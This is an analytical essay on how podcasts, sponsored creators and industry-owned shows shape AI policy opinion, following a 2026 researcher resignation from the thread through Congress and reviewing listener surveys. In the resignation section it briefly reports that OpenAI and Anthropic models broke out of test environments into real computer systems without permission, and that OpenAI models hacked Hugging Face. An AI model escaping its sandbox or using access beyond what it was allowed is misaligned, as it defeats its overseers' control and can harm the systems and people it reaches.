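The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes its own podcast. In November 2025 its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, interviewed Sacks while he was in office. Erik Torenberg, the partner who runs the firm's marketing, joined them. The firm's summary, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), promises to expose "the regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies" and to explain why open-source AI is America's secret weapon. The firm's lawyers state below the summary that views in its podcasts belong to the individuals and not to a16z, although two of the individuals in this episode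 founded the firm.

The ownership is obvious, so listeners know that technology investors are questioning an official about technology policy. But they don't hear from a questioner with different interests, who might have asked Sacks which companies would lose from his policies or what evidence would change his mind about regulation.

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live programme about technology and business that John Coogan and Jordi Hays present for three hours every weekday. It had only 58,000 YouTube subscribers at the time, according to Net Influencer, but its guests had included Zuckerberg, Altman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. NPR, in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), called its following small but influential. TBPN had about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, with more than $30 million expected in 2026. The two sides did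 not disclose the terms of the sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026).

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in the company's announcement, OpenAI (2026), that the agreement explicitly protected TBPN's freedom to choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But she also wanted the team's "comms and marketing instincts" for work outside the show, and placed the team under Chris Lehane, who directs OpenAI's relations with governments and the public. Lehane himself takes part in the argument about AI risk. The Post reported that he was among the industry figures who blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house.

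Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that he did not expect the hosts to go easier on OpenAI. He may mean it, but the company also closed TBPN's advertising business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. The sponsors had included Google's Gemini, a direct competitor of ChatGPT. A show with many advertisers can afford to lose one, whereas TBPN's presenters now depend on the company they will have to discuss most often. That dependence can affect which questions they ask without anyone giving them an order.

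### Influencers in an election year

The industry has also paid for messages on other people's channels. Build American AI is a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports industry-friendly candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would buy advertisements supporting federal AI rules in place of state ones. By August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash. It planned to spend millions defending data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

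In spring 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI had used outside vendors to cultivate left-leaning influencers. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, repeated the findings in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) and said that the advertisements, on TikTok and Instagram, were undisclosed. The group is an opponent, so its account should carry less weight than Lorenz's reporting. If the charge is correct, though, this practice is worse than ControlAI's deal with Green, which both sides acknowledge. People can discount a message when they know who paid for it, but here they would have mistaken an industry advertisement for the opinion of someone they followed because of shared politics.

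Short advertisements aimed at voters are very different from three-hour interviews. They affect what elites believe mainly through elections, because a legislator may notice that constituents have started to mention data centres but not know why.

### Patel's friends and backers

Patel belongs to neither camp, which makes the ties around him harder to judge. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* (2026) quotes a 2026 New York Times profile on how he started. As a nineteen-year-old student, he wrote to the economist Bryan Caplan, who became his first guest and introduced him to others. Steve Kuhn, a billionaire who had run a hedge fund, offered to buy a stake in the podcast. When Patel had made one episode and written a couple of blog posts, Anil Varanasi, who co-founded a networking company, asked what he would need to continue for six months and sent him $10,000. Patel later received a grant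 from the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution.

These people were backing a promising student, and the account mentions no conditions. Patel's later connections are closer to the subject of his show. In June 2024 he interviewed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on the day Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the arrival of very powerful AI. Patel told listeners that he had learned much of what he knew about AI from conversations with three people, and that Aschenbrenner was probably the most important of them. They also discussed the investment fund Aschenbrenner was starting.

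By 2025 the fund, named after the essay, controlled more than $1.5 billion, and Fortune (2026) described its founder, Aschenbrenner, as holding private discussions with chief executives, investors and policymakers. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Stripe's publishing house published the book Patel made from his interviews, according to American Affairs. Fortune (2026) reported that Aschenbrenner had shared an office with Patel and hosted parties for OpenAI and Anthropic researchers. In July 2026 he was getting married to Avital Balwit of Anthropic. The fund lost 67% of its value that month but was still up 80% for the year.

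Patel, Aschenbrenner and staff at the leading companies know one another well, and Aschenbrenner's fund makes money if he is right about where AI is going. An interview that persuades investors to share his view could help the fund. But there is no sign that Patel profits from it, and someone promoting a friend's investments would be unlikely to have written Patel's sceptical essay of June 2025. The more likely danger is that people who share offices and go to the same parties come to share assumptions, and that a host who learned the subject from his friends may not notice what they have all missed.

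Patel's sponsors raise more ordinary questions. In September 2026 they included the trading firm Jane Street, the software-testing company Antithesis, and Grok Bot, a product of Musk's company xAI. Patel recommended Grok Bot by describing how his team used it to edit the show. A funding database, StartupIntros, lists him as an investor in Antithesis, along with Patrick Collison and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and another of Patel's three teachers. The Antithesis advertisement in the episode notes does not mention the investment. But when Patel interviewed Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, he disclosed in the notes that he was an investor in MatX.

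A standing disclosure would be better than an occasional one. *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, a piece on Anthropic and the Pentagon in the technology newsletter Platformer, opens with the columnist's disclosure that his fiancé works at Anthropic and does not see his articles before publication. Readers may still suspect him of bias, but they know about the relationship that might cause it.

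### Access without journalism

Hosts can gain listeners as well as money from their guests. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast researcher at the University of Wollongong quoted by CJR, says Lex Fridman lets guests present the sides of themselves they want people to see, so important people agree to appear, and their names bring in more listeners. She calls the result "glorified PR", though she accepts that listeners can learn something from it.

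Fridman is honest that he is not a journalist, but saying so doesn't change his show's effect on other outlets. An executive who can reach millions through a gentle conversation has less reason to accept an interview with a reporter who has read the company's court filings. This would be true even if Fridman took no advertising and meant all his praise.

The American magazine publisher Bhaskar Sunkara, who has been a guest on the show, defends it by arguing that people reveal a lot about their worldview when they can talk at length. He also thinks critics should trust audiences not to be "convinced by the last person they listen to". If he is right, soft interviews do limited harm, because listeners take into account that the speaker is a chief executive. Amy Ross Arguedas of the Reuters Institute is less comfortable, pointing out that podcasts are mostly not bound by the regulation and norms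 of impartiality that apply to broadcasting, and that platforms may reward sensational or partisan material.

### Conviction first, money second

People on both sides of the argument answer accusations about funding by saying that their beliefs came first. Miles was making safety videos long before there were fellowships for it. Aschenbrenner wrote for AI safety circles before he had a fund, and Douglas, who works at Anthropic, defended the fund in Fortune (2025) as a theory of change, a way of acting on what Aschenbrenner thinks will happen. Sacks would say something similar about his investments. People tend to put money into things they believe in, so a match between someone's interests and opinions is weak evidence that the interests came first.

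Creators also say that they keep control. Green's case is persuasive because, after taking ControlAI's money, he told the Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which conflicts with the campaign's message. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype, as well as Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on his personal channel without sponsorship.

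Newspapers have owners and advertisers too. The Post disclosed in its report on paid creators that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, and CJR's article on Fridman is part of a project that a philanthropic foundation supports. AI safety donors also fund reporters. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes how the Tarbell Center places journalists in newsrooms, including NBC's, while someone else pays their salaries. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. But many newspapers publish corrections and keep advertising sales separate from reporting. Even an honest podcaster has no such separation if he reads out the advertisements, chooses the guests and owns shares in the sponsor.

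### What would tell them apart

If funding shapes what a channel says, its content should change when its funding does. TBPN offers an unusually good test because it broadcast almost daily before and after OpenAI bought it. Researchers could measure how often the presenters criticised OpenAI in each period, how hard they pressed its executives and how often its rivals appeared, then compare the results with those for a similar show whose ownership did not change. A fall in criticism at TBPN alone would suggest that ownership mattered. These totals could stay the same even if the presenters became more cautious about a few important subjects, so researchers would also have to examine how they covered OpenAI's worst weeks.

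Statements against the speaker's own interests are also informative. Two months after advertising Grok Bot, Patel released the interview in which Christiano called on AI companies to pause algorithmic progress. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, according to the notes to Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, and said he was speaking as a private citizen. A warning that AI could overthrow the government would not prove much on its own, because it also advertises how powerful the product is. A call to stop improving the product is harder to explain as marketing. The equivalent on the industry's side would be Sacks supporting a rule that hurt companies in his portfolio.

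Sponsorship contracts would show, in some cases, how much control a funder has over a video, but few creators publish their terms. A sponsor that can approve the script or withhold payment has more control than one that pays in advance and sees the video only once it is public.

But even a sincere creator can serve a funder, because the funder decides whom to help. ControlAI's message got more than two hundred times as many views through Green as it had on ControlAI's own channel, and ControlAI didn't need to change Green's mind. To measure this influence, researchers would need to know who applied for money and didn't get it. FLI could compare its thirty funded projects with those it turned down. If the rejected creators made similar videos anyway, the grants mostly rewarded creators who were already committed. If they gave up or moved to other subjects, FLI's money had changed which opinions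 people could hear.

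## The view that events, texts and lobbying matter more than programmes

Funding or buying a show makes sense only if shows influence people. Sceptics doubt that shows influence decision-makers much, because they think officials learn about AI from events, briefings, papers and the people who visit their offices. If the sceptics are right, a podcaster and a senator may raise the same worry in the same week only because both follow the news.

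Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind fits this view. On 15 July 2026, Turner, an AI safety researcher, published an essay about why he left. His story begins in February, with the news that the government was pressing Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models. He told it again on a podcast's morning show in the week of 17 August (The Cognitive Revolution, *AI in the AM*, 2026). Listeners heard his reasons in his own voice, but anyone in Washington who was interested could have read them a month earlier.

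In September a much bigger resignation reached Congress within a day. Reporters recorded most of the steps, so we can see where programmes played a part.

### Seven posts on X

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

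On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted this fear in private but chose their words to sound sensible in the press. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

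Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, but had not called it fake. In Coxon's view, researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said extreme caution was now needed.

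The first post had 115 million views by the evening of 9 September and 169 million by 13 September. X can count several views from one person, but earlier resignations drew far fewer. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), compares it with Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. All three had given much the same warning. Paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread so far because people who still worked at the companies confirmed it.

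Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo, which it probably was, but it means that a newspaper and some policy advocates were ready before the public saw the thread.

### The reaction in Washington

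By 2 p.m. on 9 September, Axios had seen a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. The letter pointed to Coxon's post, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The same day, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session of Congress on AI. By 11 September, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had asked for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

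Many of them responded with proposals they already had. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, and Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the thread with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same legislation, after a decade of hearings and forums had failed to. But Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported early on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Their staff could hardly have drafted it and found supporters in the day and a half since the thread appeared, so the thread more likely helped advance work that was already well under way.

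Many powerful people were unmoved by the warnings. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that President Trump said on 10 September that he wasn't worried. Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as cyclical panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). The House had four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of them on a narrow data-centre bill. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was simply wrong.

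Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for companies to slow down. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon nonetheless calls the essay a substantial step towards what he wanted.

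### When the programmes joined in

Broadcasters picked up the story on 9 September. The presenter of NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026) told listeners that she had seen some of the posts that day and found them quite alarming. That evening PBS News Hour discussed them with Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar. By then the thread had tens of millions of views, and much of the audience for both programmes could already have read it.

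Coxon gave more detail in interviews. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He therefore gained nothing from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing on.

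Coxon made the warning more precise in an interview with Anderson Cooper on CNN, also on 9 September. In TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he says that present AI does not threaten civilisation, but that the speed of improvement frightens him. Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were lip service, and Coxon replied that they were begging for regulation.

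People who had seen only the thread could easily have missed these qualifications. "Neither company is acting responsibly" sounds like an accusation about present conduct, but in the interviews Coxon was mostly worried about where the race would lead. Defenders of interviews say that interviews provide this kind of detail. But it came too late to influence Sanders's decision to hold a briefing, because Axios had reported his letter hours before it published its own interview with Coxon and before TMZ wrote up Cooper's.

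ABC also introduced an error that was not in the thread by calling Coxon a former safety researcher. He had worked on pretraining, so the label gave him more authority on the subject than his work did.

Over the following days, politicians used programmes to respond. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, went on the daytime talk show The View and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks from AI. The Daily, the New York Times' news podcast, followed with its episode on 14 September. The next day Sanders told NPR that Congress had received a "wake-up call" (Fadel, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'*), and Senator Mark Warner discussed safeguards on PBS News (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). In these appearances, senators used programmes to announce their views, so the appearances are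 not examples of programmes influencing senators.

Podcast interviews sometimes come before television ones. Patel released his interview with Christiano on 16 November 2026. The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026) reports in *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* that Cooper interviewed Christiano about eight days later. Perhaps Cooper's producers had heard the podcast. But Christiano had also given lectures, which Mowshowitz linked to alongside the episode, and his new seat on OpenAI's board would have interested a news programme anyway.

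### Meetings and private briefings

Sceptics also have evidence about how congressional offices learn from direct meetings with advocates. In May and June 2023 an advocate who writes as Orpheus, then working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff. The meetings began with a mass email to people who handled technology policy, as Orpheus and hath describe in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Most who replied were legislative assistants or correspondents, who do much of an office's detailed work but rank below its legislative director and chief of staff.

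Orpheus had expected them to laugh at talk of extinction. Instead they were busy, curious and short of information, and many wanted to know what a large language model was or how many companies built the most advanced ones. Few had firm opinions about the danger. Some said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried about machines like Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films.

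Interest seldom led to action. Staff who thought that AI might kill everyone were often just glad that someone else was working on it. About a tenth of the offices were considering a bill of their own or a leading role in someone else's. Orpheus found perhaps four allies who cared a lot about extinction and could help move legislation, and thought that finding them was most of the trip's value. The meetings may also have made AI a higher priority for the other offices, but Orpheus admits that staff are supposed to be polite to visitors, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they changed their minds.

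The one-sentence statement on extinction that CAIS published that May made these meetings easier. Orpheus had helped to draft it and began mentioning it to staff as soon as it came out. Orpheus judged this contribution more than a hundred times as useful as many other things they had done. Staff often asked for something in writing as well, preferably a draft bill. A three-hour interview doesn't give an aide a sentence to show a sceptical boss or legal language to copy.

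By 2026 members of Congress were asking the questions themselves. On 16 April a House subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives, academics and lobbyists while most of Washington was focused on surveillance powers and the war with Iran. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asking whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he didn't think AI would kill them but that the government should pay for serious safety research. Many members were worried about Mythos, because Anthropic had just said that it was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company would limit access to selected customers. The company's announcement had alarmed them nearly five months before Coxon's thread, and they raised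 their worries with experts in person.

Sanders's private briefing on 16 September was scheduled to last an hour and feature Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Unlike a podcast, the briefing let senators question Cotra without an audience about an incident she had examined herself. Afterwards Tegmark told Fox that concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark campaigns for regulation, so he has good reason to say this, and his remark doesn't show what any senator learned.

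Direct contact can fail, too. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. This lawmaker supported a special committee on AI partly so that their own staff would not have to spend time learning the subject. Orpheus's visits had depended on staff who wanted to learn about it. If other offices now share this lawmaker's view, the few people who brief such a committee could matter more than many meetings or podcast episodes.

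### An audience that was ready

Defenders of interviews can accept every date in the Coxon story and still deny that it supports the sceptics. In his seven posts, Coxon wrote about "self-improving superintelligence" without explaining how a system would improve itself or why its makers might lose control of it. Readers who had never met these ideas might have taken him for a crank. Years of interviews and videos could have taught the argument to so many people that he needed only a few sentences.

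Coxon's impression supports this a little. He told ABC that he had not expected a big response and that the scale of it was "really indicative of the moment being ripe". Podcasts had been discussing his subject. In the week before the thread, the hosts and guests described in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) spent three mornings on recent safety investigations and on whether companies could agree to slow down together, a question Amodei addressed in his essay a week later. Greenblatt had explained automated AI research to Patel's listeners in August.

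Under the two-step flow, interviews could have influenced even a senator who had never heard a podcast. They could have prepared the journalists who recognised the story, the aides who told their bosses that Coxon was not alone, or the engineers who shared his posts, and the senator might then have reacted to the thread because of these people.

But other things had also prepared the audience. Congressional staff were already open to the idea in the spring of 2023, when long interviews about AI danger had only recently become common, and some of them were thinking of Skynet. Coxon made the same comparison in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* (2026), saying that what is happening does not look so different from The Terminator. By September 2026 millions of people also used AI at work and had read about models escaping from tests. Someone who knew only those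 things could have understood Coxon well enough to be frightened.

The earlier resignations are also a problem for the defenders. Sharma left the same company with a similar warning seven months before Coxon and drew a tiny fraction of the views. Interviews had been accumulating for years, so if they had gradually prepared the audience, Sharma should have drawn a larger response. The summer's hacking incidents and the public agreement of senior colleagues were new, and they explain the jump more easily. Defenders might answer that people needed the interviews to understand what those incidents meant. This is possible, but it would still mean that the events determined when people paid attention.

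### Why the order of events leaves the question open

The dates rule out a few explanations. Cooper's interview cannot have led Sanders to write a letter that Axios had already seen, and the thread cannot have led Crane to ask his question in April. The order of events after 9 September is much less helpful, because several explanations fit the same sequence. A representative who called for action on 11 September might have read the thread, watched Coxon on television, heard about him from an aide, or noticed that dozens of colleagues had already spoken.

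Preparation is even harder to date, because it has no obvious beginning. If interviews taught an aide in 2024 why a self-improving system might escape control, the effect would appear only when something made the aide use that knowledge. An observer would see an event followed by a reaction, as the sceptics predict, and would see the same if the aide had learned nothing from interviews and was responding only to the hacking incidents. Experiments on persuasion can compare people who have heard an argument with people who haven't, but nobody can observe how September 2026 would have gone without the podcasts.

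The wording of officials' statements could show more about where they got their views than the date does. In his interview with Patel, Christiano gave a specific reason for wanting a pause. Unless companies first protect their models and research secrets, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly improving itself, and American companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A legislator who repeated that reasoning would probably have got it, perhaps through an aide, from someone who had followed Christiano's interview or lectures. The statements reporters quoted in September were far simpler. Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington needed to "wake up", which he could have got from the thread, the television coverage or the word "extinction" in a headline.

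## Who listens and watches

Nobody has counted how many legislators and aides have heard an argument like Christiano's, or know someone who has. Communications firms survey Washington professionals about their media habits, including podcasts in general, but not about interviews on AI risk. Video-makers know how often their videos were watched, but usually not whether any viewers work in Congress or at an AI company.

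### Podcasts in Washington

The public affairs firm DCI and the polling company Victory Phones ran their first We Ask DC survey in 2026. They got answers by phone, email and text from 400 people on a list of more than 20,000 they consider influential in Washington, including policymakers, political professionals, advocates and issue experts. Half said podcasts rival or exceed traditional media in influence, The Center Square reported, and 36% said podcasts were their main source of information while commuting.

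The first figure measures the reputation of podcasts, since someone who never listens can still think they are influential. The second measures what respondents do themselves, but only while commuting, which is a small part of the day. More than half of them spent over three hours a day on news and policy content, so an aide might hear only podcasts on the train and still get most of their information at a desk.

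DCI and Victory Phones give a margin of error of 4.85%, which is right for a random sample of 400 from a list of 20,000. It doesn't account for faults in the list, or for the possibility that people who agree to a survey about media may follow the media more than colleagues who ignore the survey. The sample also mixes officials with campaign professionals and advocates, so the share of people writing laws who listen on the way to work could be well above or below 36%.

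Avoq, a communications and lobbying firm, runs a similar survey every year. The latest (Avoq, 2026) used a panel of Washington policy insiders kept by the research company Quadrant Strategies. Avoq did not announce how many people took part. Democratic insiders followed Ezra Klein more than any other opinion leader. Republicans most often followed Jake Sherman, who reports on Congress for Punchbowl News, and insiders who identify with Trump's MAGA movement most often followed Elon Musk.

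The people in these rankings may well be influential. A year earlier, Avoq had concluded in *LinkedIn emerges as the only shared platform* (2025) that individuals such as Musk and Joe Rogan often did more than institutions to determine what insiders "see, share and believe". But the rankings don't show that anyone listens to these people for three hours at a time. Klein, who is at the top, writes a column as well as making many episodes about AI, and Avoq found that Democrats tend to follow opinion leaders through newsletters and traditional articles. Some of his followers in Congress may never have heard his interview with Buchanan. Musk has been a guest on many podcasts, but MAGA insiders favour X, which he owns and where he posts constantly.

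In 2024, Avoq surveyed 200 insiders, split equally between the parties, about their podcast listening. Just over half listened regularly, according to PR Daily's *By the Numbers*, and most of those listened every day or several times a week. More Democrats than Republicans listened regularly (58% to 44%), and many of the favourite shows came from NPR and the New York Times. Reading political newsletters was a more common habit, with about 65% of insiders doing so daily.

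Washington insiders seem to listen to podcasts only a little more than other Americans, though the surveys put their questions differently. Coleman (2025) reports in *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* that in August 2025, 54% of American adults told Pew they had listened to a podcast in the past year. In the same survey, 32% said they got news from podcasts at least sometimes, but only 10% did so often. Edison Research found in 2026 that a record 45% of Americans listened to or watched podcasts every week, according to the Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting*. Age and education could explain much of the gap between insiders and the public, since congressional offices employ many young graduates. Among graduates, 38% get news from podcasts, compared with 27% of people who did not go beyond high school, and adults under 50 are much more likely to do so than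 older adults.

Republicans and Democrats across the country are about equally likely to get news from podcasts, unlike those in Washington. But Coleman reports that 31% of Republicans who get news this way trust it more than news from other sources, compared with 15% of Democrats. If Republican staff share Republican voters' trust in podcasts, podcasts may reach fewer of them but influence those listeners more, though nobody seems to have checked.

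DCI and Avoq both sell advice on how to reach people in Washington, so they gain when clients think the old methods no longer work. Still, their numbers are fairly modest, and this interest is no reason to reject them. Roughly half of the people who work on policy regularly listen to podcasts, so officials could easily be hearing about AI risk this way. It is just as possible that they listen to podcasts on other subjects, such as elections or sports.

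### Engineers and researchers

More is known about engineers, though mostly about those who build products with AI models rather than those who train them. *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) describes a survey of 500 people, most commonly software engineers and AI engineers, by the investment firm Amplify Partners. The firm asked which podcasts and newsletters they actively learned from at least once a month. Latent Space, which covers building software with AI, ranked first among both podcasts and newsletters.

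That question is better than most of those in the Washington surveys because it is about learning and sets a minimum frequency, but the sample is a problem. Yaron presented the results at the AI Engineer World's Fair, and the respondents included people who attended the conference or watched it online. Shawn Wang, one of Latent Space's hosts, helps run that conference, so his listeners were more likely than other engineers to be asked. The result also has little to do with AI risk, since an engineer can follow Latent Space for years to learn about tools and never hear an argument about loss of control.

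Advertising is also evidence of who is in an audience, because advertisers lose money if they are wrong. Abramovitch points out that Jane Street advertises on the Dwarkesh Podcast and on Stand-up Maths, a YouTube channel, to reach mathematically gifted people it could hire as traders. Neither has an enormous audience by YouTube's standards, but a firm that keeps paying has presumably found that the right people are listening. This supports the common belief that many engineers listen to Patel. It doesn't show whether many senators' aides do, because a trading firm has no reason to find out.

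A small number of AI safety researchers have been asked directly what they listen to and watch. In 2022 the host of AXRP, a podcast of technical interviews about alignment, surveyed people on which resources they had used for more than half an hour and how useful they had found them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Ninety-nine people gave usable ratings. About two-thirds had used the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which scored 2.6, and about half had watched Miles's videos, which scored 2.7.

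The ranking was different among people paid to do technical alignment research. When the host multiplied each resource's average score by the number of people who had used it, conversations with other researchers came first and talks by researchers second. AXRP came fourth, and the 80,000 Hours Podcast dropped out of the top five. The researchers would readily recommend AXRP to colleagues but not to newcomers, for whom they preferred Miles's videos and an introductory course. This suggests that videos and general podcasts matter most before someone joins the field, and that afterwards people learn more from one another, much as Katz found with opinion leaders. However, the sample is tiny, since judging from the scores, only about eight of the paid researchers could have rated AXRP.

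### How people enter AI safety work

Miles has the best-known claim to have brought people into the field, and three people told Abramovitch that Miles had brought them in. The fifty or so people Abramovitch found all named Miles first. He later said he had messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety and met the other 46 or so over three days at Mox and at a social evening called Taco Tuesday. He accepted that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. After Miles, the names that came up most often were The Cognitive Revolution (an interview podcast) and AI in Context.

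Michaël Trazzi, who makes a podcast called The Inside View and short clips for TikTok, offered a simpler explanation in his comments on Abramovitch's work. He said people think of Miles when asked for an AI safety YouTuber because Miles started years before anyone else, was for a long time almost the only person making such videos, and shows his face in them. If he is right, the poll measured fame, and the three careers are its only evidence of influence. Trazzi had also met several people who said they had discovered AI safety through his own podcast.

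A larger survey is not necessarily more reliable. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, spread a questionnaire as widely as it could. In a comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, one of the organisers estimated from the timing of the replies that about half had come from Miles's audience. Those replies would make Miles look enormously important to how people discover AI safety, whether or not he was.

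Effective altruists, many of whom go on to work on AI safety, answered a bigger and more careful survey in 2024. Of those surveyed, 17.9% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Fewer had first heard of it from a podcast (8.3% of men and 4.4% of women). Of the 136 people who named a podcast, half had been listening to the writer Sam Harris and about 5% to Klein. More people, roughly a fifth of both men and women, said podcasts had helped them get involved later on, compared with 59% who named 80,000 Hours and 45% who named personal contacts.

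80,000 Hours has a website, career advisers and a newsletter as well as a podcast, so nobody can tell how many of the respondents who first heard of effective altruism from it did so through interviews. It also helped to distribute the survey, which could have inflated their number. When the researchers left out everyone who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the proportion who had first heard of effective altruism from it fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, so the result held up reasonably well.

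Joining effective altruism is also a different decision from taking a job in AI safety. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that recordings alone usually persuade people. Among the most committed respondents, 61% said that personal contact had been important, and 23% said that podcasts had. Respondents could choose several answers, and many probably heard an interview, talked to a friend about it and then read something.

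### AI in Context's audience

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for its video channel, AI in Context. It expected the channel's first long video, a dramatisation of *AI 2027*, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, an average of a little over nine minutes per view, or 29% of its length. A second video, about Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of viewing.

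The first video took about nine weeks to make and the second about eleven, and writing the script was the slowest part. The team estimated that they cost roughly $160,000 and $174,000, including about 450 hours of staff time for each. That is about 11 cents per hour of viewing for the first and 40 cents for the second. The estimate for the first video depends on the value assigned to staff time, and 80,000 Hours had earlier told Abramovitch that the total was $126,000.

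The team knows much less about the viewers, and has no good data on who they are or whether they do anything differently after watching. It thinks an hour of video might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they may be paying less attention, but they are also less likely to have found the organisation otherwise. Someone who interviews important people told the team that the first video was the only thing that had made an impression on them, but this is one person's judgement about an unknown number of people.

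The team also has not published any count of the actions viewers took. Both the team and Miles have put links under videos for viewers who want to help, and they could easily record traffic through those links. But by the end of 2025 the people behind AI in Context had not settled what they wanted viewers to do, so it is hard to say whether the videos were succeeding.

### What a dollar buys

Abramovitch and his colleague Austin Chen modelled their comparison of channels on the way health charities compare the cost of a year of healthy life. They began with the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person, and adjusted it for quality. The formula in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* is

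quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

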